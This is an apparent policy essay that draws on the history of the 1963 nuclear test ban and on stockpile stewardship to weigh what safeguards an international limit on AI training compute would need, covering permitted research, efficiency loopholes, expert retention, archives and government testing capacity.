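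The staff report for Muskie's arms control subcommittee called the arms race "only marginally restrained" by the inconvenience of testing underground. It also noted that testing had virtually disappeared as a public issue after 1963. The treaty did in a sense make Americans relax, as the Chiefs had predicted, but the ones who relaxed were those who had been campaigning against nuclear tests.

It is less clear that the safeguard delayed a full ban. The staff report attributed the delay to the old dispute over inspections. By 1971 seismologists could identify much smaller explosions from a distance, and Muskie thought the American demand for inspections rested on "extremely weak technical grounds." In 1972 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included the former weapons laboratory director Herbert York, argued that much of the opposition to a full ban came from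 a desire to develop new weapons, retest old ones and keep the laboratories vigorous, rather than from fear of cheating.

The Chiefs provided some evidence for this. In March 1977 they advised against a full ban and called an aggressive underground programme essential "in keeping with the safeguards," according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). They were using a promise that had helped the 1963 test ban through the Senate to argue against a further ban. The safeguard gave them a presidential commitment to cite, but it did not create their opposition, because they had wanted to test in every environment before it existed.

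Defenders of the safeguard reply that there would have been no treaty without it. This is persuasive for 1963, when the Chiefs could probably have blocked the treaty. Ending American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere also mattered for health. Burr and Montford cite a study, completed in 2001, that tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

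But the need for a promise in 1963 doesn't justify one with no upper limit or end date. In July 1977 the Chiefs rated support for the first safeguard as only "marginally adequate" for a period when the country carried out about 20 tests a year. It is hard to say how many tests would have satisfied a requirement to be "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing." Kennedy had at least presented the tests as a stopgap until a fuller ban.

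### What a limit on AI training could leave open

The test ban's main public benefit was less fallout, which people enjoyed even while the weapons improved, but a limit on training compute is meant to hold back capability itself. If a company can reach the same capability in a way the limit allows, it can obey the limit and still defeat its purpose. The first safeguard helped the test ban by making the forbidden tests less necessary, but making forbidden training runs less necessary could ruin an AI limit.

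Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a limit in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people because it might cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. The ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations.

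The case for continuing is strongest for safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limit only once there is a field of safety research with years of success, so a limit that stopped this research might never end. Researchers could keep studying existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained above the proposed ceiling by mid-2025. The draft also lets an international technical body permit larger runs for safety evaluations.

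Defensive security work could continue too. Companies could use existing models to find and repair software weaknesses, and governments could prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can replace a limit. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour attackers, and even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. A limit would give defenders time to catch up, but only if they kept working.

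Companies could also train smaller and more specialized models. The draft encourages research on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and it allows exemptions from the ceiling for uses such as self-driving vehicles.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could adapt them with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. It is less clear whether developers could look for better ways to run them. The draft's definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes prompting (giving a model better instructions without changing it). But according to the commentary, the research ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used to run models as well as those used to train them.

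### Why the line is harder to draw than between air and ground

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions according to where they took place. An explosion in the air broke the treaty whatever its purpose, and other countries could sample the debris. The distinction between air and underground tests was still slightly blurred, since many underground tests vented radioactive material into the atmosphere.

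Limits based on an explosion's purpose caused more trouble. The United States carried out 27 "peaceful nuclear explosions" and the Soviet Union 116, according to Brookings' *Global Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1945-1998*. The cap of 150 kilotons on underground weapon tests needed a second treaty to cover peaceful explosions, because otherwise either side could have disguised a weapon test as a peaceful explosion.

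"Safety research" also describes a purpose, and work done for safety can make a model more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples of how this happens:

- A safety method may be useful for other ends as it stands. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same training can instil whatever values the raters prefer, including Chinese Communist Party ideology.
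- Others may repurpose a safety tool. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks can also serve to train it to do so.
- Safety research may produce an insight that later improves capability. Some people try to understand how a model works internally in order to judge whether it is safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs.

More efficient algorithms cause a different problem, because they let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to a third each year. If this trend continues, then after *t* years a training run at a legal ceiling of C will produce a model that would have needed C × 3ᵗ at the start. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could after four years train a model that would once have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 81 times the limit,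 without breaking it.

The same trend undermines the free zone at the bottom, because work that looked safely small when the governments signed could become dangerous within a few years. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would match what a run of 10²⁴ can do at the start. Sixteen H100 chips, which were common in 2025 and together cost about $500,000, can do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to do 10²⁴.

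Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The treaty's negotiators faced nothing quite like this, because underground tests became more informative over time without bringing back atmospheric fallout.

For these reasons the draft also bans research that would greatly improve general training methods, and research into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Banned research would also be much harder to detect than a large training run, which is a problem for the safeguard on monitoring.

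A company could stop all large training runs and set its existing models to work on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is now out of date, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading companies. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

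### Which safety research rivals can share

Recent work on cooperation between the United States and China mostly examines what they could safely share, but an agreement to limit AI must first settle what each may do at home. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint work: it could speed up progress in the most advanced AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The last two matter mainly when the two sides work together, while the first two, which affect the balance of capability, remain even if each side works alone.

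Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification one of the better areas for cooperation. A method for confirming how much compute someone used probably reveals nothing about how to build a better model, but it might reveal secrets about chips. A rival could also build a flaw into the method and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They also favour shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what both sides already know.

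They are more cautious about shared computing facilities, which a partner could use for other purposes, and about methods for testing models. Good tests often include ways of drawing out a model's best performance. For instance, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more willing to discuss testing. He thinks exchanging approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities could be one of the most valuable results of the dialogue. He admits that learning to test for a capability is sometimes close to learning to build it, and would switch to broader discussion if technical exchanges looked too risky. RAND prefers to begin with less technical topics such as incident reporting. It acknowledges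 that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American methods eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

Sheehan proposes as a rule of thumb that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. This is sensible for judging one technique at a time, but a limit also has to account for their combined effect. Thirty-five techniques that each added 2 per cent would together double a model's capability. In practice, capability can't be measured this precisely. At present nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, let alone estimate what percentage a research project would add.

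### A test for deciding what to leave open

A government could put four questions to each kind of work:

- Does it reduce the compute needed to reach the capabilities that the limit is supposed to prevent?
- Would the government still want this work to be legal if its rival did it equally well?
- Can outsiders distinguish it from forbidden work by something they can measure, such as the number of chips, rather than by what the researchers say it is for?
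- What would people lose if it stopped, and would the loss make the limit harder to end?

The question about compute should come first, because work that steadily lowers the compute needed will defeat the limit, however useful the work is. The question about the rival guards against wishful thinking. The Chiefs knew that the Soviet Union would test underground too, and accepted the treaty anyway. An American official following their example might want to protect research on algorithms above all, since it would keep the country competitive. But China could reason the same way, and if both countries continued that research, the limit would mean little within a few years.

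Applied to the work discussed above, the test gives roughly these answers:

| Work | Does it lower the compute needed? | Can outsiders recognize it by measurement? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models for ordinary services | No | Largely; with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips | Leave open |
| Repairing software with existing models | No | Only partly, because searching for flaws to repair looks like searching for flaws to attack | Leave open |
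| Training small models with known methods | No | Yes, by compute | Leave open, with approval for larger runs |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Rarely, though it may reveal how to get more from a model | Only partly | Leave open, but restrict the sharing of sensitive methods |
| Studying how models work internally | Sometimes | No | Leave open, and review findings that could make training cheaper |
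| New safety training methods | Sometimes | No | Approve case by case |
| More efficient general training methods | Yes | No | Close, or lower the ceiling to match |

New safety training methods are the most difficult case. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so researchers could not try a new safety method on a large model until the international body had added it. If the body moved slowly, it could delay the research needed to end the limit, but if it moved quickly, it might approve methods that mainly make models more capable. Because either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions, each might also suspect the other of blocking a useful method for competitive reasons.

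Lowering the ceiling would let governments avoid a ban on efficiency research, but not for long. To offset a threefold efficiency gain each year, they would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds each year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would then have to worry about clusters of 16 chips. To make the limit last longer, governments would probably have to restrict at least some research on algorithms.

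The AI version of the first safeguard should also drop the word "aggressive." A general promise to pursue all permitted work as hard as possible would draw researchers towards work on efficiency, where they could gain the most while formally complying. It would be safer to name the fields that the country will continue to fund, above all safety and defence, and to set a date for reviewing the list. The review should come well within four years, before efficiency gains make the list out of date.

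## Keeping laboratories and experts capable during a ban

The Joint Chiefs' second safeguard was a promise to keep modern laboratories that would attract and hold good scientists. While underground testing continued, it did much to keep those scientists interested and capable, because designers could try out their ideas and see whether they were right. In September 1992 the United States stopped testing and had to find another way to keep its experts skilled. The decades since then are the best available evidence on whether a country can maintain a skill it no longer practices.

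### From a nine-month pause to a lasting programme

President George H. W. Bush signed a spending law on 2 October 1992 with an amendment that initially suspended nuclear tests for nine months. According to Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, the United States had exploded about one warhead a week at the height of the Cold War. Bush also stopped the production of new weapons, so the factories lost their orders at about the same time as the laboratories lost their tests.

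In 1993 Congress set up a stockpile stewardship programme by law. Its purpose, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, from design to manufacturing and certification. This purpose is close to the second safeguard. When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, the safeguards attached to the treaty never took effect, but stewardship continued because it had its own law and budget.

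The moratorium has lasted too, despite a recent scare. In 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it has many ways to do so without a nuclear explosion. They add that later statements by senior officials did not clear up what Trump meant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) that the moratorium was still in force in July 2026. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for nuclear tests in the budget request for 2027.

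### How to look after a weapon without exploding it

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, oversees three laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia), four production sites and the old test site in Nevada. Contractors employ about 59,000 people at these sites. Until 1992 they had little reason to study how weapons age. The country usually replaced a weapon after 10 to 15 years, within its design lifetime, according to a Los Alamos presentation (Webster, 2012). Once production stopped, the existing warheads had to last indefinitely.

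Stewardship starts with inspection. Technicians take warheads apart and look for deterioration. An aged part may still work, though, so scientists need to know how it would behave during an explosion, and they have three main kinds of experiment for finding out:

- In hydrodynamic experiments, they use explosives to crush a mock weapon made with a substitute for plutonium. The metal gets so hot that it flows like water. At Los Alamos, two accelerators set at right angles take X-ray pictures of the implosion inside a steel vessel.
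- In subcritical experiments, they compress real plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- In high energy density experiments, they use lasers or huge pulses of electricity to reproduce, in a tiny sample, the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding weapon.

None of these shows a complete weapon going off. Scientists combine the results in computer models, which they check against records of more than a thousand past tests. Webster notes that the later tests carried extensive instruments and that the laboratories now reanalyse the old data. Scientists with an improved model may therefore learn more from a 1970s test than the people who conducted it could. But the supply of such data is fixed, and it doesn't cover untested designs.

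Engineers replace parts that are wearing out. This refurbishment, called life extension, is meant to keep a weapon in service for another 20 to 30 years. Officials then certify the stockpile each year. Engineers change as little as they can. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group overseeing the refit of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, told the Congressional Research Service that small differences in the nuclear package may have major effects on performance. When his team did not fully understand how the original makers had produced a part, it repeated their process as exactly as possible.

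### What the money bought

Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for stewardship from fiscal 1996 to fiscal 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. On average it gave slightly more than presidents asked for. Congress has since increased funding to $20.4 billion for fiscal 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law, and the NNSA has asked for $27.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

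These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they cover all work on warheads, including factories, transport and guards. The item closest to the second safeguard is research, technology and engineering, which received $3.3 billion in regular 2026 funding and would receive $4.6 billion under the 2027 request. That request contains nothing for academic programmes, a separate budget line that received $100 million in 2026. This cut seems odd for an agency that depends on attracting young scientists, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to restore some of the money.

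Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes from 1993 to 1999 and designed much of stewardship, saw facilities partly as a way to retain staff. Gibson and Spivey, writing in a Los Alamos magazine, quote the former laboratory director Siegfried Hecker on Reis's idea that each laboratory needed an "anchor facility", like the big department store in a shopping mall. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, the world's largest laser, and Los Alamos got the X-ray machine for hydrodynamic experiments. The programme also paid for a series of the world's most powerful computers. Livermore's laser became the first machine to produce more energy from fusion than its beams put in, the kind of result that attracts physicists to a laboratory.

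Most technical assessments of the programme have been favourable. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that those responsible for maintaining the weapons had better tools by 2012 than a committee had expected ten years earlier. Marvin Adams, a member of the 2012 panel, said that scientists understood the weapons even better than before, as quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012). Charlie Nakhleh of Los Alamos told Gibson and Spivey that stewardship had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations" of its early advocates. Nakhleh was in charge of weapons physics there, so the council's more measured verdict probably deserves more weight.

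Progress has also been slow in places. In September 2025 Los Alamos used a proton beam to film plutonium in motion for the first time at that facility since 2007. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) also describes one hydrodynamic test that took eight years of work.

### Fogbank and the limits of written records

The best-known failure of stewardship involves Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 that outside experts believe sits between the warhead's two stages. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed more for the refit that began in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) recounts that by then the NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the plant except for a small pilot facility.

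The agency saw the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, relearn the process at the pilot facility in the meantime, and develop a substitute as a fallback. It did none of the three properly. The plant, the first new manufacturing facility at the Y-12 site in Tennessee for 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot facility stopped for a time when managers moved the money to other warheads. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

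In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

The problem arose because the NNSA had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, and the new version produced a purer material than the old one. The warhead depended on an impurity, so the agency had to change the process to put it back, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal article. Better records might have helped, but people don't record a detail if they haven't noticed that it matters.

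People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some used Fogbank to argue that the country could not refurbish old weapons indefinitely and should design new ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that the agency only had to give the problem some emphasis.

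GAO's report supports the critics of management, but not the claim that expertise was never lacking. It states that the NNSA lacked the knowledge, specialists and facilities to make Fogbank. Bad management then made the loss expensive. The agency did recover the process, for about a thousandth of what the country had spent on stewardship by then, though it had advantages that another team might lack, including a surviving pilot plant and at least some records.

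The same GAO report describes a less famous case that may be more worrying. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, the NNSA spent time and money on a new material to satisfy a military requirement from the 1960s. The military no longer needed the requirement, but took about four years to notify the NNSA and formally change it. The Air Force officer who was supposed to oversee the project did not have the technical or managerial expertise to do so. Laboratories can only serve as a safeguard if the government employs people who can judge their work.

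### The people and plants that no one secured

In 2009 the Congressional Research Service collected warnings about the state of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned of "a serious brain drain" of veteran designers and technicians. The director of Livermore said that lower funding for computing was making it harder to improve the physics in weapon models. A consultant to two laboratories complained that lack of money had crippled research on boosting, a process essential to all modern warheads. The overall budget was growing by about 5 per cent a year at the time, and some people argued that the laboratories could ease staff shortages by spending a little less on new buildings.

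More than 30 years after the last test, staffing remains a problem, though money is no longer short. In its 2026 report, GAO found that the NNSA had listed 46 research facilities to repair, improve or build over 20 years, but had never fully worked out what staff it would need. Its contractors estimated that they would need an extra $1.2 billion a year for scientists, engineers and technicians, more than the agency had expected to spend on staff, equipment and buildings together. Officials thought the figures unreliable and put them aside to meet a deadline for the buildings plan, though they have since outlined steps to do the staffing analysis.

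The safeguards left out the factories, which had an even weaker claim to support. At Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble warheads, power lines were 30 to 50 years old in 2009, and a serious fault could have blacked out the plant. The greatest loss was at Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in today's weapons. It stopped production in 1989 and closed for good in 1992, and Schwitters writes that Los Alamos has only partly rebuilt the capabilities of Rocky Flats. The NNSA is now trying to reach 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as it can. Its 2027 request for modernizing production is $8.8 billion, nearly twice its request for research. Some of that is for new military demands, but some is surely needed because of decades of neglect.

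### Whether confidence can last without tests

Opponents of a test ban maintain that an explosion is the only way to be sure a weapon will work. Their argument gets stronger with time, because every refit changes something and takes the weapon a little further from the design that engineers tested. Hannah's insistence on copying the original process and the Navy's strong preference for Fogbank over any substitute, because of its record in nuclear tests, suggest that the people doing the work take this seriously. The designers are also aging. One who was 30 at the last American test was 64 in 2026, so before long nobody at the laboratories will have seen an explosion confirm or refute a prediction of theirs.

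Supporters can point to the same episode. In 2000 the Los Alamos computer models were not good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. By 2007, with the ban still in place, they had improved so much that the NNSA began developing a substitute that it hoped to certify without a test. There is also a competitive argument for not testing. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. A country that starts with more data and better computers therefore has a lot to gain from a halt, provided it keeps the people who can use them.

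It is hard to see what would settle the dispute. *Stockpile stewardship past, present, and future* paraphrases the 2012 panel as concluding that the country can maintain its weapons without tests if it supplies enough resources and a national commitment. If something goes wrong, supporters can say that the commitment fell short. Opponents would accept nothing but a test. Since 1992, officials have judged that no test is necessary. They depend on the programme, but their financial interest is ambiguous because expressing doubts can also bring in money. On the evidence so far, stewardship has preserved the understanding of existing weapons well, but the ability to make them much less well.

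Others worry that stockpile stewardship has preserved too much. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, put that question to physicists who are choosing what to work on. The question has become more pressing because the laboratories' purpose is changing. In April 2026, the head of the NNSA told a House committee that the agency would no longer be only a steward of science and would concentrate on producing weapons (Williams, 2026). The 1993 law preserved skills without specifying how the country should later use them. Anyone who supported stewardship as a step towards disarmament has reason to feel misled.

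### Which AI skills would fade under a limit

Only the government could employ nuclear weapon designers in the United States, so when it stopped testing, no one else would pay them to stay in practice. But under a limit on AI training like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues, customers would still pay most AI engineers to work on the models it allows. A safeguard that subsidized AI engineers in general would therefore waste most of its money.

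But customers won't pay companies to maintain skills that are useful only for banned work. The skills at risk are those that people use only in very large training runs and those that companies have little commercial reason to develop. The table gives a rough division.

| Skill | Would commercial work preserve it? | What the government might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Running and adapting existing models | Yes | Enough staff of its own to check what companies claim |
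| Managing a very large training run, including what to do when it goes wrong | Hardly, since teams would break up | A few teams on retainer, practising below the limit |
| Predicting from small models what a large one will do | Partly | Research on small models, checked against logs of earlier large runs |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Only as far as customers or the law demand | Testers, computing and guaranteed access to models |
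| Making models cheaper to train | Yes, if the limit allows it | Nothing, because this work undermines the limit |

The research on prediction is the closest AI equivalent to nuclear stockpile stewardship. It would use small training runs in place of subcritical experiments and logs of past large runs in place of old nuclear test data. This could work only if companies had kept the logs.

Retainers are less familiar in AI, but the NNSA essentially paid one when it spent $24 million in a year to keep an assembly plant on standby. The contract should specify what a company's engineers may work on, because the best of them would presumably rather do something new than rehearse, and they might drift into research on efficiency. It should also cover no more teams than necessary, because companies paid to stay ready for large training runs could easily become a lobby for resuming them, much as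 the Joint Chiefs used their safeguards to argue against a full test ban.

### Experts inside the government

The US government has less AI expertise of its own than it had nuclear expertise in 1992. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that AI is the first technology of this importance to be led by private companies without any government having developed or nurtured it. It says that officials who understand advanced models have little power over them, and that those with power lack the specialized knowledge. It describes a similar problem in China, which still has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

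The largest American group of government testers is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or block its release. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to assess their hacking abilities.

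CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced him. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the executive order.

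The removal of Burns would be an unfortunate precedent for a safeguard meant to attract experts. Almost everyone who has trained the largest models did so at a handful of companies. If a past job at one of them can end a government career within a week, few good candidates will apply. An AI version of the second safeguard could give the head of the testing body a fixed term, allow dismissal only for misconduct or poor performance, and set conflict-of-interest rules in advance. It could also protect a minimum number of technical posts, and count how many people fill them and how long they stay, which no version of the nuclear safeguard required.

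The NNSA itself offers a more stable arrangement to copy. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Weapon scientists are well placed to do this because they know which answers would be dangerous, and companies cannot lawfully acquire that knowledge. The scientists' careers also don't depend on the AI industry. But their expertise covers only a small part of what advanced models can do.

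Testers need practice as well as jobs. During a limit, they would see few new models of the largest size, just as weapon designers saw no new explosions. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested keeping designers capable by holding a competition every five years to design simplified warheads. For AI, one team could hide a dangerous ability or a flaw in an existing model, and another could try to find it. This exercise would be cheap enough to run every few months and, unlike most of what the weapons laboratories do, would show fairly clearly whether the experts are still capable.

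### Computing reserved for the state

A government that has to borrow a company's machines cannot easily check that company's claims. The NNSA already has some capacity of its own. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that in 2025 the agency began running OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, to help with work such as research on plutonium ageing. The government owns the computer but depends on OpenAI for the models. If OpenAI lost interest during a long limit, Los Alamos would need the right to keep using the models and people who could maintain them.

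This safeguard should include enough computing power to run and test the most capable existing models and to practise training below the limit. Much more would be counterproductive, because China could not tell from outside whether a large government cluster was for testing or for a secret training run, and would probably assume the latter. The United States could reduce the suspicion by declaring the cluster and letting inspectors count its chips, as long as they did not need to see the classified work.

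### Archives that someone can use

Rocky Flats shows why good records matter. From 1952 to 1989, its staff documented how they made pits. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of their reports, notebooks and welding procedures in a vault in Denver. The plant is gone, but Kritter, who manages weapons data at Los Alamos, says in *The knowledge issue* (2026) that the records help people who make pits at the laboratory now. Kritter also stresses the lessons that manuals leave out, which one person has to teach another.

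An AI archive would be easy to copy and would not corrode, but it could fail as the Fogbank records did. A model's weights, the numbers that a company sets during training, are the obvious thing to save, but they don't record how the model was made. To train a comparable model later, a new team would also want the data, the code and the exact versions of the software. Logs of failed runs and notes on what engineers changed halfway through may be the most useful material, as well as the least tidy. Interviews should start before the teams break up. Even the weights need some care, because the chips and programs that run them will go out of use.

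The only convincing way to check the archive is to use it. Once a year, a team that did not build the original model could repeat a small training run from the records alone and compare the results. Any difference would point to something nobody had written down. After an earlier refurbishment ran two years late, the NNSA drew much the same lesson, that its staff should demonstrate processes "early and often" and be wary of assuming they can do something again because they did it before.

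Deciding who owns the records is harder than deciding how to store them. They are among a company's most valuable secrets, some of the training data may be private or under copyright, and a thief who stole a full set could skip years of work. A single national vault would be an attractive target for thieves. It would be safer for each company to keep its own sealed copies under a government security standard, with the law stating who may open them and when. The company would be paid for the storage and fined if its copies failed the yearly check. The government would also need a claim on the archive if the company went bankrupt or came under foreign ownership.

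AI may also make old records more useful. Los Alamos now has a chatbot, Terrier, that can search more than two million classified documents. Its manager calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's papers. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, said most of the people who created the information "are no longer here."

A stored advanced AI model could help a new team find documents and relearn how to train a large model, which is more help than the team could get from files like those left by retired Fogbank chemists. That should make the second safeguard cheaper for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. It also means that neither Washington nor Beijing can count the other's experts to judge how fast it could resume training.

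## Staying ready to resume what the agreement forbids

In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs asked for the means to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" because the United States had been too slow to resume testing two years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. After the Soviet Union started again on 1 September 1961, the United States took two weeks to set off a bomb underground and almost eight months to begin a series in the air. For a few years, the government paid for the ability to resume faster.

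### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, and might extend the halt year by year. No treaty bound the United States or the Soviet Union. Eisenhower also told the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons, to keep the ability to test, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947-1997* (2002).

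In the Pacific, officials let the ability to resume testing lapse. They doubted that the United States would ever test in the atmosphere again, so they cut the authorized staff of the task force that ran the Pacific tests from 945 to 206. They also disbanded the group of scientists who linked the task force to the laboratories. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided that it no longer needed to be able to resume tests at Enewetak, the main Pacific site, within 12 months.

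The Nevada site stayed readier, partly by luck. Ogle (1985), who had led the test division at Los Alamos, writes in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the AEC used the site during the moratorium for nuclear rocket research, work on detecting underground explosions and plans for digging canals with bombs. These projects kept contractors, weather forecasters and firing crews at work. They also paid for eight or ten underground spaces where a bomb could be exploded, though most of the money went into tunnels when the weapon designers needed vertical holes.

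By the summer of 1961 many officials expected to resume testing, but they avoided preparations that anyone might notice. At the end of August the AEC had still not authorized drilling new vertical holes, because of the risk of publicity. It had also not bought enough of the special cable that carries data from an explosion, although suppliers were quoting delivery times of one to three months and then delivering one to four months late. According to an estimate in a planning paper of 17 August, the site could handle only a few useful tests, perhaps four.

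Moscow announced its decision on 30 August and carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest man-made explosion ever. On 31 August the AEC dropped its secrecy rules and aimed for a first test on 14 September. It told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than learning anything. The bomb went off on 15 September. About an hour later, radioactivity escaped from the tunnels, ruining most of the data and making some of the tunnels unusable for a month. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the first 11 underground tests all leaked significantly.

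The atmospheric test series, Operation Dominic, began on 25 April 1962. Boyne (2012), who served in a bomber crew during the operation, writes in *Big Bang* that its commander first had to recall people who had moved to other jobs, whereas the Soviet Union had kept its test programme intact. The commander also needed a test site, and Enewetak was awkward because the United States held it in trust for the United Nations. President Kennedy let the British test in Nevada in exchange for the use of Christmas Island. The operation eventually used 95 ships, 233 aircraft and more than 19,000 people.

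Even then, the high-altitude tests, which were the hardest part, went badly. They needed missiles to carry the warheads, and the first success came only in July. Later that month a Thor missile burned on its launch pad on Johnston Island and scattered plutonium around the pad. The series ended in November 1962, 14 months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Some of the delay came from Kennedy, who disliked the idea of atmospheric tests, rather than from lack of readiness. By Boyne's dates, he approved preparations on 10 October and gave final permission only on 2 March, so nearly five of the eight months fell between his two decisions. A better-prepared task force would also have had to wait for him, although it might have spent the time working on its missiles.

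Four of Ogle's colleagues, who completed his book after his death, warn against taking comfort from the underground test of September 1961, because the people who made it possible were available only by chance. They argue that a country can respond quickly only if it keeps essential people and equipment busy with closely related and clearly useful work. Two of the four had worked on the readiness programme and all four favoured testing, but events in Nevada and the Pacific support them on this point.

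### Rehearsing in the Pacific

Kennedy said of the Soviet surprise that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault," and the programme that began in 1963 was meant to keep the United States from being caught unprepared again. According to an online exhibit by Sandia, the weapons laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, the Air Force formed a special unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. It converted three jets, known as NC-135s, into flying laboratories, one for each weapons laboratory. It also kept B-52 bombers to drop the bombs and other aircraft to collect samples from the explosion clouds.

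For work in the Pacific, the aircraft used bases on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and the rocket launch pads were on Johnston Atoll, some 860 miles away. Planners listed the facilities they would need across the region in the three-volume *Facilities and Support Requirements Plan*, known as the Gray Book, which reached at least nine editions.

From 1964 to 1968 the task force held a full rehearsal in the Pacific every year. B-52s dropped dummy bombs full of devices that imitated the magnetic and radiation effects of an explosion, and the crews of the NC-135s practised recording them. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people, 170 of them from Sandia.

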